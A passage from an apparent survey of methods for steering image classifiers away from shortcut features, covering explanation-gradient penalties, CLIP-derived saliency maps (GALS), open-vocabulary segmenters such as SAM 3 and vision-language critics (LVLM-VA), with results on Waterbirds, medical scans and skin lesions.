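Ross concluded from the experiments that the penalty "actually changes why our model makes predictions". The evidence for this is good for those small networks, and it doesn't depend on the first premise because it comes from accuracy on altered inputs. A hospital whose data all contained the shortcut could check only the explanations, so it would have to rely on the premise.

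### Highlighted phrases and corrected explanations

Researchers were asking people for reasons as well as labels before deep networks became common. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, worked with film reviews labelled positive or negative. An annotator highlighted the phrases that justified each label, about eight or nine per review. The researchers made copies of each review with one phrase deleted, and required the classifier to be less sure about the copy. For a positive review $x$, a copy $v$ and a linear classifier with weights $w$, the constraint is

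$$w \cdot x - w \cdot v \geq \mu$$

The left side is the contribution of the deleted phrase, so this constraint makes relevant evidence count for more, while the penalty from Ross and colleagues makes irrelevant evidence count for less. The constraint also requires choosing $\mu$, the size that contribution should reach, which Zaidan and colleagues tuned on held-out reviews. The constraint was soft, so training could violate it but incurred a penalty.

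With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting only half of the reviews gave 91.7%. In a timing study, three of the four annotators took roughly twice as long when they marked phrases as well as labels. The aim was to learn more from each review, and the test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the result doesn't show whether highlights protect against shortcuts. A follow-up, *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008), treated the highlights as imperfect evidence about the correct classifier and modelled how an annotator chooses them.

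*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) describes *explanatory interactive learning*, which moves the person inside the training loop. The system picks an example and shows the user its prediction with an explanation from LIME. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts that should not have mattered. The system then adds copies of the example with those parts randomised and the label unchanged, and retrains.

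These copies are called counterexamples, and they constrain the model's outputs directly. A faithful explanation helps the user notice the mistake, but the new examples correct it. For a linear classifier, Teso and Kersting show that the copies push the weights on the randomised parts towards zero, much as a gradient penalty would. However, someone must decide how to randomise a part, which is easy for a grey patch but harder for the scenery behind a bird.

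Teso and Kersting compared counterexamples with the gradient penalty on pictures of clothing with decoy patches like those in Decoy MNIST. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample per training image, and about 85% with either three per image or the gradient penalty. Simulated users supplied complete and correct feedback, so feedback from real users might improve accuracy less. Corrections also did little for one type of linear classifier on the toy colour images, because it tended to spread its weights over both rules.

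Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the penalty to a shortcut that nobody had deliberately added to the data. They photographed discs of sugar beet leaf, some infected with a fungus, on a nutrient gel, agar. A network trained on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths, detected infection with 99% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. Grad-CAM maps showed that for infected leaves the network was using the agar, which reflected light differently under infected samples.

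A biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The researchers retrained the network with a penalty on gradients in background regions, taken at the last convolutional layer instead of at the input pixels. They had no test images without the shortcut, so they replaced the background in the existing ones with an average colour, computed in two ways.

| Test images | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
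|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the non-leaf regions | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the full image | 50% | 82% |

The uncorrected network fell to chance level in the last row. The corrected network did better on both kinds of altered image, but was still less accurate on them than on the originals. It may still have used the background a little, or the altered images may have been harder for other reasons. On ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves, no penalty setting the researchers tried made the network fully ignore the background.

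Schramowski and colleagues state that their method assumes faithful explanations can be computed and the user's feedback is right. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) lists the 2017 loss, abbreviated as RRR, among the methods of explanatory interactive learning. In the sugar beet study, the feedback was one general judgement, that the background never matters, but applying it still required a leaf tissue mask for every image.

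## From a task description to a saliency map

Petryk and colleagues keep the penalty on input gradients but replace masks like those in the sugar beet study with maps from CLIP. They call their method GALS, short for Guiding visual Attention with Language Specification. It works in four steps:

1. A person describes the subject of the task in the style of a caption, because CLIP learned from captions. For Waterbirds the phrases are "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird".
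2. CLIP scores every training image against each phrase. Grad-CAM, applied to that score and to the last convolutional feature maps of CLIP's image network, gives a grid of 7 by 7 values.
3. Software averages the grids for the two phrases, scales the values to lie between 0 and 1, and enlarges the result to the 224 by 224 pixels of the image. If one phrase gives a grid of zeros, which happens rarely, the other phrase's grid is used alone.
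4. A ResNet-50 trains on the images and labels with an extra term in its loss.

For a batch of $m$ images, with $A_i$ the map for image $x_i$ and $y$ the classifier's output, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} y_i \cdot \log \hat{y}_i \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i}\left|\frac{dy}{dx_i}\,(1 - A_i)\right|$$

A pixel with a map value of 0.9 adds a tenth of its gradient to the penalty, and one with a value of 0.1 adds nine tenths. Petryk and colleagues use graded values instead of zeros and ones because they treat the map as an estimate of how likely each pixel is to matter for the task. The estimate is rough because each grid cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is too coarse to follow the outline of a wing. And if the scaling stretches every map to the full range, the map's peak counts as certainly relevant even when CLIP detects little in the image that fits the phrase.

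The phrase only has to name something CLIP can find. It doesn't describe how waterbirds differ from landbirds, which the classifier still learns from the labels. After training, the classifier works without CLIP or the phrase.

### Results on birds, meat and people

Petryk and colleagues compared GALS with other methods that don't use background labels. One of them, the Attention Branch Network (ABN), learns an attention map without guidance from language. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the standard Waterbirds dataset and on the version without exceptions.

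| Method | Waterbirds-95% | Waterbirds-100% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.07% | 34.31% |
| Weighting by class size | 73.66% | 34.82% |
| ABN | 65.03% | 41.56% |
| CLIP alone, choosing between class names | 43.46% | 46.73% |
| Logistic regression on CLIP's image features | 56.85% | 32.15% |
| GALS | 76.54% | 56.71% |

On Waterbirds-95%, GALS beat the next best method by 2.88 points, which is not much more than the spread between repeated runs, and it scored well below the 86.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with group labels. On Waterbirds-100%, where group labels cannot help, it beat ABN by 15.15 points and CLIP alone by about 10. Logistic regression did worse there than CLIP alone, which suggests that CLIP's features also encode the background and that training on biased labels makes the classifier rely on it more.

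The peaks of the RISE maps also fell on the bird more often than the best baseline's did, by 9.4 percentage points on Waterbirds-95% and 12.8 on Waterbirds-100%.

The other two tests used photographs with naturally occurring shortcuts. On the five cuts of red meat, with the phrases "an image of meat" and "a photo of meat", accuracy was 71.20%, compared with 67.39% for ordinary training and 69.44% for ABN. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from ignoring sauce, because the training photographs also contain wrong labels and odd colours, and there are no outlines of the meat to check the explanations against.

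For the third test, Petryk and colleagues labelled photographs of people "man", "woman" or "person" according to the words in their captions. The training set has more than twice as many men as women. With phrases about "a person", the share of women classified correctly rose from 66.8% to 74.2%, while the share of men fell from 83.6% to 79.8%. Two fairness measures improved by 41% and 45% relative to the best baseline, which for both was weighting by class size. One measure compares the predicted ratio of men to women with the true ratio, and the other compares the pattern of outcomes for the two groups. Weighting misclassified 11.2% of men as women, about as many as GALS (11.8%) and more than ordinary training (6.2%). GALS improved on weighting mainly by misclassifying fewer women as men, 22.6% instead of 28.6%.

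### Same images, different phrase

The background task on Waterbirds-100% directly tests whether a phrase can determine which of two rules a model learns when both fit the training images equally well. Petryk and colleagues relabelled only the validation and test images, and used the phrases "nature scene", "outdoor scene" and "landscape", each after "a photo of" and "an image of". They combined the six maps by taking the highest value at each pixel instead of the average, so a location counted as relevant if it was relevant to any of the phrases.

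GALS raised worst-group accuracy by 7.32 points, from 72.90%, and the average over groups by 2.22 points, from 86.75%.

The background is easier to target because an ordinary network already leans towards it, as its 34.31% accuracy on the worst group of the bird task shows. The landscape phrases therefore reinforced what training was already doing, while the bird phrases had to counteract it. The bird phrases produced a larger gain in percentage points, but the network still misclassified about 43% of its worst group, which a network sorting only by bird would not do.

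Adding the published averages for the two tasks helps separate the effect of the phrases from other influences. When bird and background match, an answer is right under both sets of labels or wrong under both; otherwise it is right under exactly one. They match in two of the four groups, so a single network's group-averaged scores on the two tasks can add up to at most 150%.

| | Score on birds | Most it could score on backgrounds | Score of its counterpart on backgrounds | Smallest possible difference |
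|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.83% | 80.17% | 86.75% | 6.6 points |
| GALS | 79.72% | 70.28% | 88.97% | 18.7 points |

The two GALS networks therefore learned clearly different rules from the same images. But the two ordinary networks, which were trained without phrases, also differed, possibly because the relabelled validation images affected which trained network the researchers kept. The weight $\lambda$ also changed, from 10,000 for birds to 1,000 for backgrounds. A cleaner experiment would change only the phrases and score both networks on both sets of labels.

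Language probably shifted the balance between the rules here, since the gap between the guided networks is much larger, but it did not completely exclude either rule.

### Drawing a better map

Petryk and colleagues used a convolutional version of CLIP, but many later systems use a version built on a *transformer*, which divides the image into patches that exchange information. Grad-CAM suits this architecture less well. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, point out that CLIP's score comes from one summary vector, so the patches in the last layer have no gradient. Using the layer before it produces maps with bright spots in unrelated places. Their method instead uses gradients to weight what each patch contributes to the summary vector inside the attention layer.

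Zhao and colleagues want maps that are faithful to CLIP, and they check this by deleting and restoring pixels to see how the score changes. But if CLIP's score for "a photo of a bird" rises because of the lake, a faithful map highlights the lake, and a classifier trained on that map learns that the lake is relevant. For supervision, GALS therefore needs maps that show where the bird is, whether or not CLIP used it.

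Research on *weakly supervised segmentation* has that goal. It tries to label every pixel of an image when the training data say only which objects are present. WeCLIP, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Frozen CLIP*, starts with Grad-CAM on CLIP, as GALS does, but scores the image against a list of background words as well as the object classes. The scores pass through a softmax, which turns them into shares that add up to 1. With only two words, "bird" and "lake", and scores $s_b$ and $s_l$, the share for the bird and its gradient with respect to a feature map $F$ are

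$$p_b = \frac{e^{s_b}}{e^{s_b} + e^{s_l}}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_b}{\partial F} = p_b(1 - p_b)\left(\frac{\partial s_b}{\partial F} - \frac{\partial s_l}{\partial F}\right)$$

A feature map that responds to ripples might raise both scores, because captions about ducks often go with pictures of ponds. In GALS it would count as evidence for the bird. Here its effect on "lake" is subtracted, so it gets no weight if it raises both scores equally.

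WeCLIP then refines the map with a small trainable network on top of CLIP. The network estimates which pairs of positions belong together, and each position passes some of its score to the positions it resembles. If the first map covers only a duck's head, the score can spread to the body. CLIP stays fixed during training, so without this step the errors in its maps would not change.

*Frozen CLIP-DINO* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes WeCLIP+, which adds features from DINO, an image network trained without labels or captions. Segmentation is usually scored by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. On the test images of PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard dataset with 20 kinds of object, the IoU averaged over classes was 77.2% for WeCLIP and 83.9% for WeCLIP+. Both systems were trained on the dataset's own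 image labels and scored on finished segmentations of everyday objects, so these figures are little evidence of how well either would find what an arbitrary phrase describes.

*Exploring CLIP's Dense Knowledge for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2025), also from the same field, changes the text given to CLIP. It has a language model supply attributes for each class, so that CLIP compares the image with more than the class name.

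### Word lists for the background

Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025), in *Learning to Look*, used WeCLIP+ maps to train a classifier on Decoy MNIST. They used "digit" for the object and "background", "dark", "black", "corner", "patch", "box" and "corner patch" for the background, and they acknowledge that the last four describe the planted square. The network reached 96.19% accuracy on test images, compared with 52.8% for ordinary training and 99.0% for Ross and colleagues' penalty with exact masks.

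GALS requires a person to know only the name of the object, but anyone who adds words like "corner patch" to the list must already know about the shortcut.

*Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification* (Yang, 2026) uses less specific lists for photographs, naming water, shores and vegetation for birds, and plates, utensils, sauces and side dishes for meat. Yang reports that a general-purpose list also works well. Someone who knows what usually surrounds the object could write such a list without knowing which part of it predicts the label.

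Each word goes into an odd phrase, such as "a clean origami of bird". This wording comes from an earlier segmentation method, where it gave better maps than the other wordings tried. Because the wording affects the quality of the map, a person who writes an ordinary sentence may not get the best map CLIP can produce.

### How often the map finds the object

Few studies measure how well saliency maps from CLIP locate a phrase outside the standard object classes. *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) measures this on nearly 2,000 artworks with boxes drawn around figures and objects such as angels, beards and ointment jars. For each phrase, software kept the part of the map above a threshold and drew a box around the largest connected piece. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.30, a lenient cutoff, and each method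 used the threshold that worked best for it.

| Map | IconArt | IconArt, large objects only | ArtDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 13.9% | 25.1% | 26.8% |
| CLIP Surgery | 28.8% | 66.2% | 52.3% |

CLIP Surgery changes how CLIP processes the image when producing a saliency map, and needs no further training. It was the best of the seven methods overall on both collections, and Grad-CAM was the worst on IconArt. No method got more than 9% right on IconArt objects that fill less than 1% of a picture.

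Paintings are a hard test for a model trained mostly on photographs. GALS also needs only higher values on the bird than on the lake, not a correct box, and the birds in Waterbirds are much larger than an ointment jar in an altarpiece. But even among the large objects in IconArt, Grad-CAM found only a quarter, while CLIP Surgery found two thirds using the same CLIP model. A poor map therefore doesn't necessarily mean that CLIP lacks the concept.

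CLIP sometimes lacks a concept for the word it is given. In a painting of the crucifixion, the maps for "thief" were weak or inconsistent, and one marked only one man's feet. Schneider concludes that CLIP has no stable visual concept for "thief" in this setting, and no method of drawing maps can recover what the model does not encode. When 33 participants ranked the maps, they agreed closely about "snake" but very little about "lustful", which may have no correct region.

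Whether a better map makes a better classifier depends on the loss. Yang trained the same network on Waterbirds-100% using maps from three sources and either the GALS loss or a newer loss that compares the map with the classifier's class activation map.

| Source of the maps | Worst group, GALS loss | Worst group, newer loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on convolutional CLIP | 38.1% | 76.2% |
| Grad-CAM on transformer CLIP | 57.2% | 72.6% |
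| WeCLIP+ | 40.9% | about 85% |

With the newer loss, the WeCLIP+ maps were clearly the best and the transformer CLIP maps were the worst, but with the GALS loss the transformer CLIP maps did far better than the WeCLIP+ maps. A more complete outline of the bird is a likelier reason for WeCLIP+'s advantage with the newer loss than sharp edges, which can't explain much of it because that loss shrinks each map to the coarse grid of the classifier's feature maps.

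Yang also damaged 15% of the WeCLIP+ maps before training. Blurring these maps, or inverting them to mark the background, changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100% by less than a point. On the meat photographs, accuracy fell by about two points, which is within the spread between runs. This is good evidence that scattered errors do little harm, but the test didn't cover errors repeated on every image of one kind, such as including the water under every duck. Yang warns that a classifier may inherit such systematic errors.

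### Phrases that CLIP cannot ground

When CLIP's map misses the object, GALS discourages the classifier from using the right evidence. If the map is high on a plate and low on the steak, for example, the factor $1 - A$ puts nearly the full penalty on the steak and spares the plate. Petryk and colleagues show examples from both the meat and the bird images in which CLIP's map highlights the wrong region and the trained classifier fails to ignore the distractor.

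Instructions that forbid something don't fit this pipeline directly. All the phrases in GALS name what is relevant. A person has to translate "Do not use the background" into a phrase for the object or, with WeCLIP+, a list of words for the background.

Phrases that combine several ideas cause a different problem. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) applied Grad-CAM to CLIP on a picture of a red square and a green circle. The map for "a green circle" was correct. The map for "a green square", which was not in the picture, highlighted both shapes, as if "green" had been matched to the circle and "square" to the red square. On a photograph of a dog behind a flowerpot, the map for "a dog" was centred on the dog, but the map for "a dog behind a pot" was scattered over the dog, the pot and the background.

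If this behaviour is general, "the bird, not its reflection" would probably highlight both. But the evidence is a handful of pictures from a transformer version of CLIP, where Zhao and colleagues found that Grad-CAM highlights unrelated places anyway. Some of the scatter may therefore come from Grad-CAM. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues suspect a cause inside CLIP, because single neurons respond to several features, such as circles and squares, but they found only a weak correlation between this overlap and CLIP's tendency to confuse the features.

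CLIP may bring biases from its training data, possibly including gender or racial stereotypes. These biases matter for the test on photographs of people, which depends on CLIP's maps for "a person". If those maps were less accurate for some people, the classifier would get worse guidance on images of them. The published scores compare classifiers and don't measure the maps' accuracy separately for men and women.

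Even a perfect map of the right object includes everything in the object's pixels, such as a person's clothes or a digit's colour. Yang and colleagues met this problem on ColoredMNIST, where each digit has its own colour in training and the colours are reversed in the test. A map for the word "digit" covers the coloured strokes without separating their shape from their colour. So they also cut each map down to a thin band along the digit's edge, a step that no phrase had specified. With this step, the network reached 64.88% accuracy on the test images, compared with 0.1% for ordinary training.

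## Segmenters and vision-language critics as sources of masks

CLIP learned to match whole images with captions, so researchers have to work backwards from its matching score to find where an object is. Open-vocabulary segmenters take an image and a phrase and output a mask of the pixels the phrase refers to. They learn locations directly, because their training data include outlines to compare those masks with.

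### From a noun phrase to an outline

CLIPSeg, an early example, keeps CLIP fixed and adds a small trainable decoder. The decoder takes activations from several layers of CLIP's image network, adjusts them according to the vector for the phrase, and scores each pixel.

Another approach chains two models. Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts free text, draws boxes around whatever it matches to the phrase. Segment Anything (SAM), a network that Meta trained on over a billion masks and released in 2023, then turns each box into an outline. SAM doesn't receive the phrase in this pipeline, so if the detector boxes the wrong object, SAM still produces a sharp outline of it.

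Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, combine the two steps in a single network. SAM 3 accepts a noun with optional modifiers, such as "striped cat", and returns a mask for every matching object:

1. Two encoders turn the image and the phrase into vectors, and a fusion network adjusts the image vectors in light of the phrase.
2. A set of *object queries*, learned vectors that each search for one object, propose boxes and masks. Each gets a score for how well its object matches the phrase, assuming that the phrase applies to something in the image.
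3. A separate *presence* score estimates whether the phrase applies to anything in the image. The final score for each object is its own score multiplied by the presence score.

Carion and colleagues separated predicting whether a concept is present from locating it, because context from the whole image helps the model recognise a concept but can make it harder to locate. They also trained the model on *hard negatives*, phrases naming things that are not in the image but that the model might mistakenly find there. In a shorter training run, using 30 hard negatives per image raised the correlation between predicted and true presence from 0.44 to 0.68, while accuracy in locating objects hardly changed.

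On its own benchmark, SAM 3 scores 54.1, compared with 72.8 for people, 24.6 for the strongest earlier system and 3.3 for Grounding DINO combined with SAM. The score multiplies localisation accuracy by the presence correlation, so a model that finds objects for phrases that don't apply does very badly. SAM 3 and Grounding DINO are much closer on COCO, a standard dataset of everyday objects, where their boxes score 56.4 and 45.7 respectively. A person making masks for a classifier often knows that the object is present, as in Waterbirds, where every photograph contains a bird. Localisation accuracy is then more relevant than the combined score, and SAM 3 reaches 65.9 compared with 77.0 for people.

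SAM 3 does not accept long descriptions. For those, Carion and colleagues have a multimodal language model propose simple noun phrases, inspect the resulting masks and try again until the masks fit the description. An instruction like "the bird, not its reflection" would need this method. A part of an object needs its own phrase, because the model's behaviour is undefined if someone types "fish" and then draws example boxes around tails only. Even simple nouns can be ambiguous. For example, "mirror" may or may not include the frame.

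### Specialist words and medical scans

SAM 3 is much weaker on specialist vocabulary. Its average precision, a standard detection score, was 61.0 on one collection of varied datasets but 15.2 on another whose labels include many specialised terms. Ten-shot fine-tuning raised the latter score to 36.5.

The drop can be large on medical images. In *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images*, Xu, Udupa and colleagues (2026) gave SAM 3 the single word "lesion" as a prompt for scans of several organs. They measured the result with the Dice score, which is twice the area of overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas.

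| Scans | The word "lesion" | A box around one lesion, no text |
|---|---|---|
| Brain metastases | 0.69% | 74.39% |
| Pancreatic tumours | 3.96% | 82.25% |
| Liver tumours (CT) | 23.95% | 75.91% |
| Stroke lesions | 42.46% | 68.44% |
| Lung tumours | 62.36% | 83.90% |

The box makes the task much easier because Xu and colleagues took it from the correct answer for the same slice of the scan. In *Medical SAM3*, Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2026) object to such comparisons because a clinician or another detector would have to supply the box in practice.

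A more specific phrase than "lesion" might also work better. Jiang and colleagues used the clinical term for each structure and measured an average Dice score of 54.0% over ten tasks, though most of the tasks used different kinds of images from Xu and colleagues' scans. Retraining the whole model on 263,705 existing mask annotations from 33 medical datasets raised the average to 77.0%, but the test images came from the same datasets as the training images. *MedSAM3* (2025) reports that the original SAM 3 confuses medical terms with similar meanings.

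A short phrase can probably replace a hand-drawn mask for a photograph of a bird, but it is often not enough on its own in medicine, where hand-drawn masks are most expensive.

### Boxes from radiology reports

Hospitals already have radiology reports that describe where a finding is. *Looking in the Right Place for Anomalies* (Kashyap, Karargyris and colleagues, 2020) used such reports to train a classifier that predicts whether an opacity, a pale area on a chest X-ray, is in the right or left lung.

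A rule-based program searched each report for a finding, checked whether the report affirmed it or ruled it out, and extracted its location. If the report gave no location, the program filled in the most likely one for that kind of finding. A second network took the X-ray and standard location phrases, such as "right lower lung zone", and predicted a box. It was trained on 2,000 X-rays with boxes and matching location phrases from radiologists. On another 643 X-rays, its boxes had an average IoU of 0.544 with the true ones.

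One term in the classifier's loss compared its Grad-CAM map with the predicted box, pixel by pixel. Another penalised the classifier if it could still recognise the finding with the highlighted area hidden. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.74 to 0.77 for the right lung and from 0.74 to 0.78 for the left.

Kashyap and colleagues say that the improvement was mostly in localisation, and they question how closely localisation and accuracy are linked. They also didn't vary a known shortcut in the test images, so the gain might come from the extra information in the boxes rather than from the network no longer using irrelevant evidence.

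### Judging the classifier's own explanations

A segmenter given a phrase marks the same region whatever the classifier has learned. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, instead start with the classifier's explanations and use a large vision-language model (LVLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, to judge them. They call the method LVLM-Aided Visual Alignment, or LVLM-VA. It corrects a classifier that someone has already trained:

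1. **Select images.** The method keeps the training images with the lowest output entropy, which are the ones the classifier is most confident about. The reasoning is that shortcuts are easy to learn and lead to confident predictions. On knee X-rays with hospital tags as the shortcut, 56% of the selected images had a tag, compared with 25% in a random selection.
2. **Explain the predictions.** DeepLIFT-SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, gives each pixel a share of the difference between the class score and its average over reference images.
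3. **Divide the image into clusters.** The method groups pixels by position, with more weight on those that raised the class score.
4. **Get a written critique.** A critic model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, receives the image, the clusters, an overlay of the two, the correct label and a written description of the class. It writes down what each cluster covers and whether that is relevant.
5. **Turn the critique into a mask.** A judge model converts the text into a yes or no for each cluster. The mask covers every cluster judged irrelevant.
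6. **Retrain.** The classifier trains further with the gradient loss from Ross and colleagues, on batches that mix masked images with ordinary ones.

The clustering step uses a *Gaussian mixture*, which describes a distribution as a sum of $J$ bell-shaped components. If $\Phi_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ and $z_i$ its position, the weights and the quantity to maximise are

$$p_i = \frac{\max(\Phi_i, 0)}{\sum_k \max(\Phi_k, 0)}, \qquad \sum_i p_i \log \sum_{j=1}^{J} \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(z_i \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)$$

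Here $\mu_j$ and $\Sigma_j$ are the centre and spread of component $j$, and $\pi_j$ is its share of the positive attribution. A tag that fills 1% of an X-ray but receives 30% of the positive attribution counts for 30% of the fit, so it is likely to get its own component. Each pixel is assigned to its most probable component, so the clusters cover the whole image.

Koebler and colleagues used seven clusters for medical images. With too few clusters, one can cover both the shortcut and the core feature. On the knee images, the accuracy of the verdicts was 0.68 with three clusters, 0.84 with five and 0.86 with seven or nine.

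The class descriptions are one or two sentences long. The one for arthritic knees lists narrowed joint spaces, bone spurs, worn cartilage and denser bone. However, Koebler and colleagues also tell the critic in its prompt which features are spurious: the letters R and L for the knees, and adhesive bandages and squares in the corner for the other two datasets. The experiments therefore show that a critic can find a shortcut somebody has described, but they do not test whether it would notice an unknown one from the class descriptions alone.

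### Results on digits, knees and skin

On Decoy MNIST, a small network corrected with LVLM-VA nearly matched one corrected with exact masks in both accuracy and the share of attribution outside the decoy patch. Only 256 training images had masks, but a grey square in a corner is easy to describe and to separate from the digit.

The medical tests were harder. The knee task, which had 1,000 training images, was to distinguish healthy joints from those with moderate osteoarthritis. The researchers had added hospital tags to half of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. For skin lesions, half of the 1,800 benign training images contained coloured bandages, compared with ten of the 1,800 malignant ones. The worst-performing groups were arthritic knees with tags and malignant lesions with bandages.

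Koebler and colleagues compared their method with three others. Subsampling shrinks every group to the size of the smallest. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to images that an earlier classifier misclassified. Deep Feature Reweighting, from Kirichenko and colleagues, retrains only the last layer on balanced data. The figures are averages over seven training runs with a ResNet-50.

| | Knees, average | Knees, worst group | Skin, average | Skin, worst group |
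|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 58.8% | 3.0% | 74.0% | 23.0% |
| LVLM-VA | 59.5% | 19.1% | 74.9% | 44.6% |
| Subsampling | 48.7% | 34.6% | 63.8% | 50.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 56.9% | 4.7% | 72.4% | 31.0% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 57.1% | 2.6% | 68.7% | 17.7% |

LVLM-VA was the only method that raised worst-group accuracy on both datasets without lowering the average. Subsampling had the best worst-group accuracy on both, but it discards most of the data to make the groups equal in size. The skin dataset has ten malignant images that contain bandages, so subsampling leaves 40 images for training. Its average accuracy on the knee dataset was no better than random guessing, which would score about 50% on every group.

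LVLM-VA improved the classifier, but the corrected version still got about 81% of arthritic knees with tags wrong, far more than a coin toss would. The tag probably still had a strong influence on its answers.

The choice of critic affected the size of the gain on the knee images:

| Critic and judge | Clusters from | Verdict accuracy | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Gaussian mixture | 1.00 | 0.20 ± 0.09 |
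| GPT-4o | Gaussian mixture | 0.87 | 0.16 ± 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | Segment Anything | 0.87 | 0.11 ± 0.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Gaussian mixture | 0.42 | 0.09 ± 0.02 |

Better verdicts went with larger gains, but results varied widely between runs, and even GPT-4o-mini's poor verdicts brought some improvement. Among openly available models, Llama 4 Scout had a verdict accuracy of 0.88 and Qwen3 had 0.46.

Verdict accuracy is hard to interpret because the paper defines it in two ways. The main text describes it as whether a cluster flagged as spurious contains part of the shortcut, so a critic could score 1.00 while missing most of the tags. The supplement defines it as the share of clusters overlapping the shortcut that the critic flagged, which a critic could maximize by flagging everything.

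With the same critic, Segment Anything led to a smaller gain than the Gaussian mixture. Koebler and colleagues explain that it often put the tag and parts of the knee in the same segment. The critic can't label such a segment correctly, since marking it irrelevant penalises the knee and marking it relevant spares the tag. For knees, the critic is instructed to mark a mixed cluster as irrelevant unless it contains a large part of the relevant area. This experiment used the 2023 version of Segment Anything to divide up the whole image, so it doesn't show how well a segmenter would do if prompted for the tag by name.

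In a user study, 18 people with a data science background and some familiarity with medical imaging answered 26 questions about the two medical datasets. They agreed with the model's choice of irrelevant clusters in 88% of cases and with the critic's reasoning in 87%. In 86% of cases, they said the explanations after correction fitted their expectations better. These results support the masks and the appearance of the corrected maps, but people can prefer the knee classifier's new map even though the classifier still misclassifies most of its worst-performing group.

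### Deleting patches from a vision transformer

These experiments used ResNet-50, an older, convolutional network. In *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet, and found that it already exceeded 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. A shortcut that misleads a convolutional network may therefore be a poor test for a transformer, and the researchers turned to knee X-rays, skin lesions and a dataset in which photographs of cartons often carry Chinese watermarks.

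Their method removes the shortcut from the input and uses no explanation penalty. It sorts images into two clusters by their internal representations, then looks for patches that are typical of one cluster and unlike anything in the other. A vision-language model describes these patches and a language model summarises the descriptions, so that an expert can decide which cluster reflects a shortcut. The method then deletes every patch in a new image that resembles the shortcut patches. A transformer can process the remaining patches without replacements for the deleted ones. The researchers then retrain the last layer on images with the patches removed.

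| Dataset | Original, worst group | Patches deleted | Last layer also retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knees | 37.3% | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| Skin lesions | 51.7% | 61.0% | 74.7% |
| Cartons | 69.0% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Deletion gives a more direct guarantee than a penalty. If the method finds all of the tag, the network can't respond to what the tag looks like, whereas a penalised network still receives the tag and may use it. In the knee images, the method deleted at least one patch from every image with a tag and none from images without one. The gain is much larger than LVLM-VA's 16 points, but the two studies used different networks and amounts of training data, so the difference doesn't show that deletion is generally better.

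Kuhn and colleagues chose the shortcut cluster with a formula in all the experiments, so language played no part in these accuracy figures. The formula favours clusters dominated by one class where the classifier is confidently right about that class and confidently wrong about the other. They used the descriptions in a separate study, in which 50 people read summaries of the patches without seeing any pictures and identified the shortcut 91.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% by chance. Someone still has to decide whether a feature is a shortcut for a given task. Kuhn and colleagues note that Chinese characters are irrelevant to recognising a carton but could be good evidence of where a photograph comes from.

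### Naming the object or naming the distractor

The prompt for a segmenter or critic can name what is relevant, as in "a photo of a bird", or what is spurious, as in "the letters R and L". Koebler and colleagues used both approaches. On skin images, the critic checked whether each cluster focused on the lesion, and the penalty applied to clusters that did not. On knee X-rays, the critic could not identify which parts of the joint mattered, so the penalty applied only to clusters with a tag.

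Errors in the mask have different effects depending on which approach produced it:

| Problem | Words name the object | Words name the distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | penalty on the whole image | no penalty |
| Mask too small | penalty on part of the object | part of the distractor escapes |
| Mask too large | some background escapes | penalty may reach the object |
| Second shortcut in the background | penalty covers it | it escapes |

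For example, if a segmenter given the word "lesion" found almost none of a brain metastasis, and its nearly empty mask were used to mark the relevant area, the loss would penalise reliance on the tumour along with everything else. If the same segmenter missed a hospital tag, the classifier would train on that image as usual. Naming the distractor is therefore safer when the segmenter or critic recognises the core feature poorly. A letter on an X-ray is also much easier to recognise than the signs of arthritis.

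Its weakness is that it covers only the listed shortcuts. On the skin images, naming the lesion also penalised shadows and reflections that nobody had mentioned. Shortcuts often come in groups, and Kuhn and colleagues cite earlier evidence that removing one can make a classifier rely more on another. On the CelebA portraits, where gender is the known shortcut, their own method picked out clothing colour, jewellery and neckties.

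Naming the object fails when the person can't say what the relevant evidence is. Koebler and colleagues point out that experts may have learned to recognise a condition by intuition and find it hard to describe. A description can also be too narrow. If the skin around a lesion helped with the diagnosis, a mask for "lesion" would discourage the classifier from using it.

Neither wording helps where a bandage covers part of a lesion, because the two then share pixels.

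## Sentences about words and table columns

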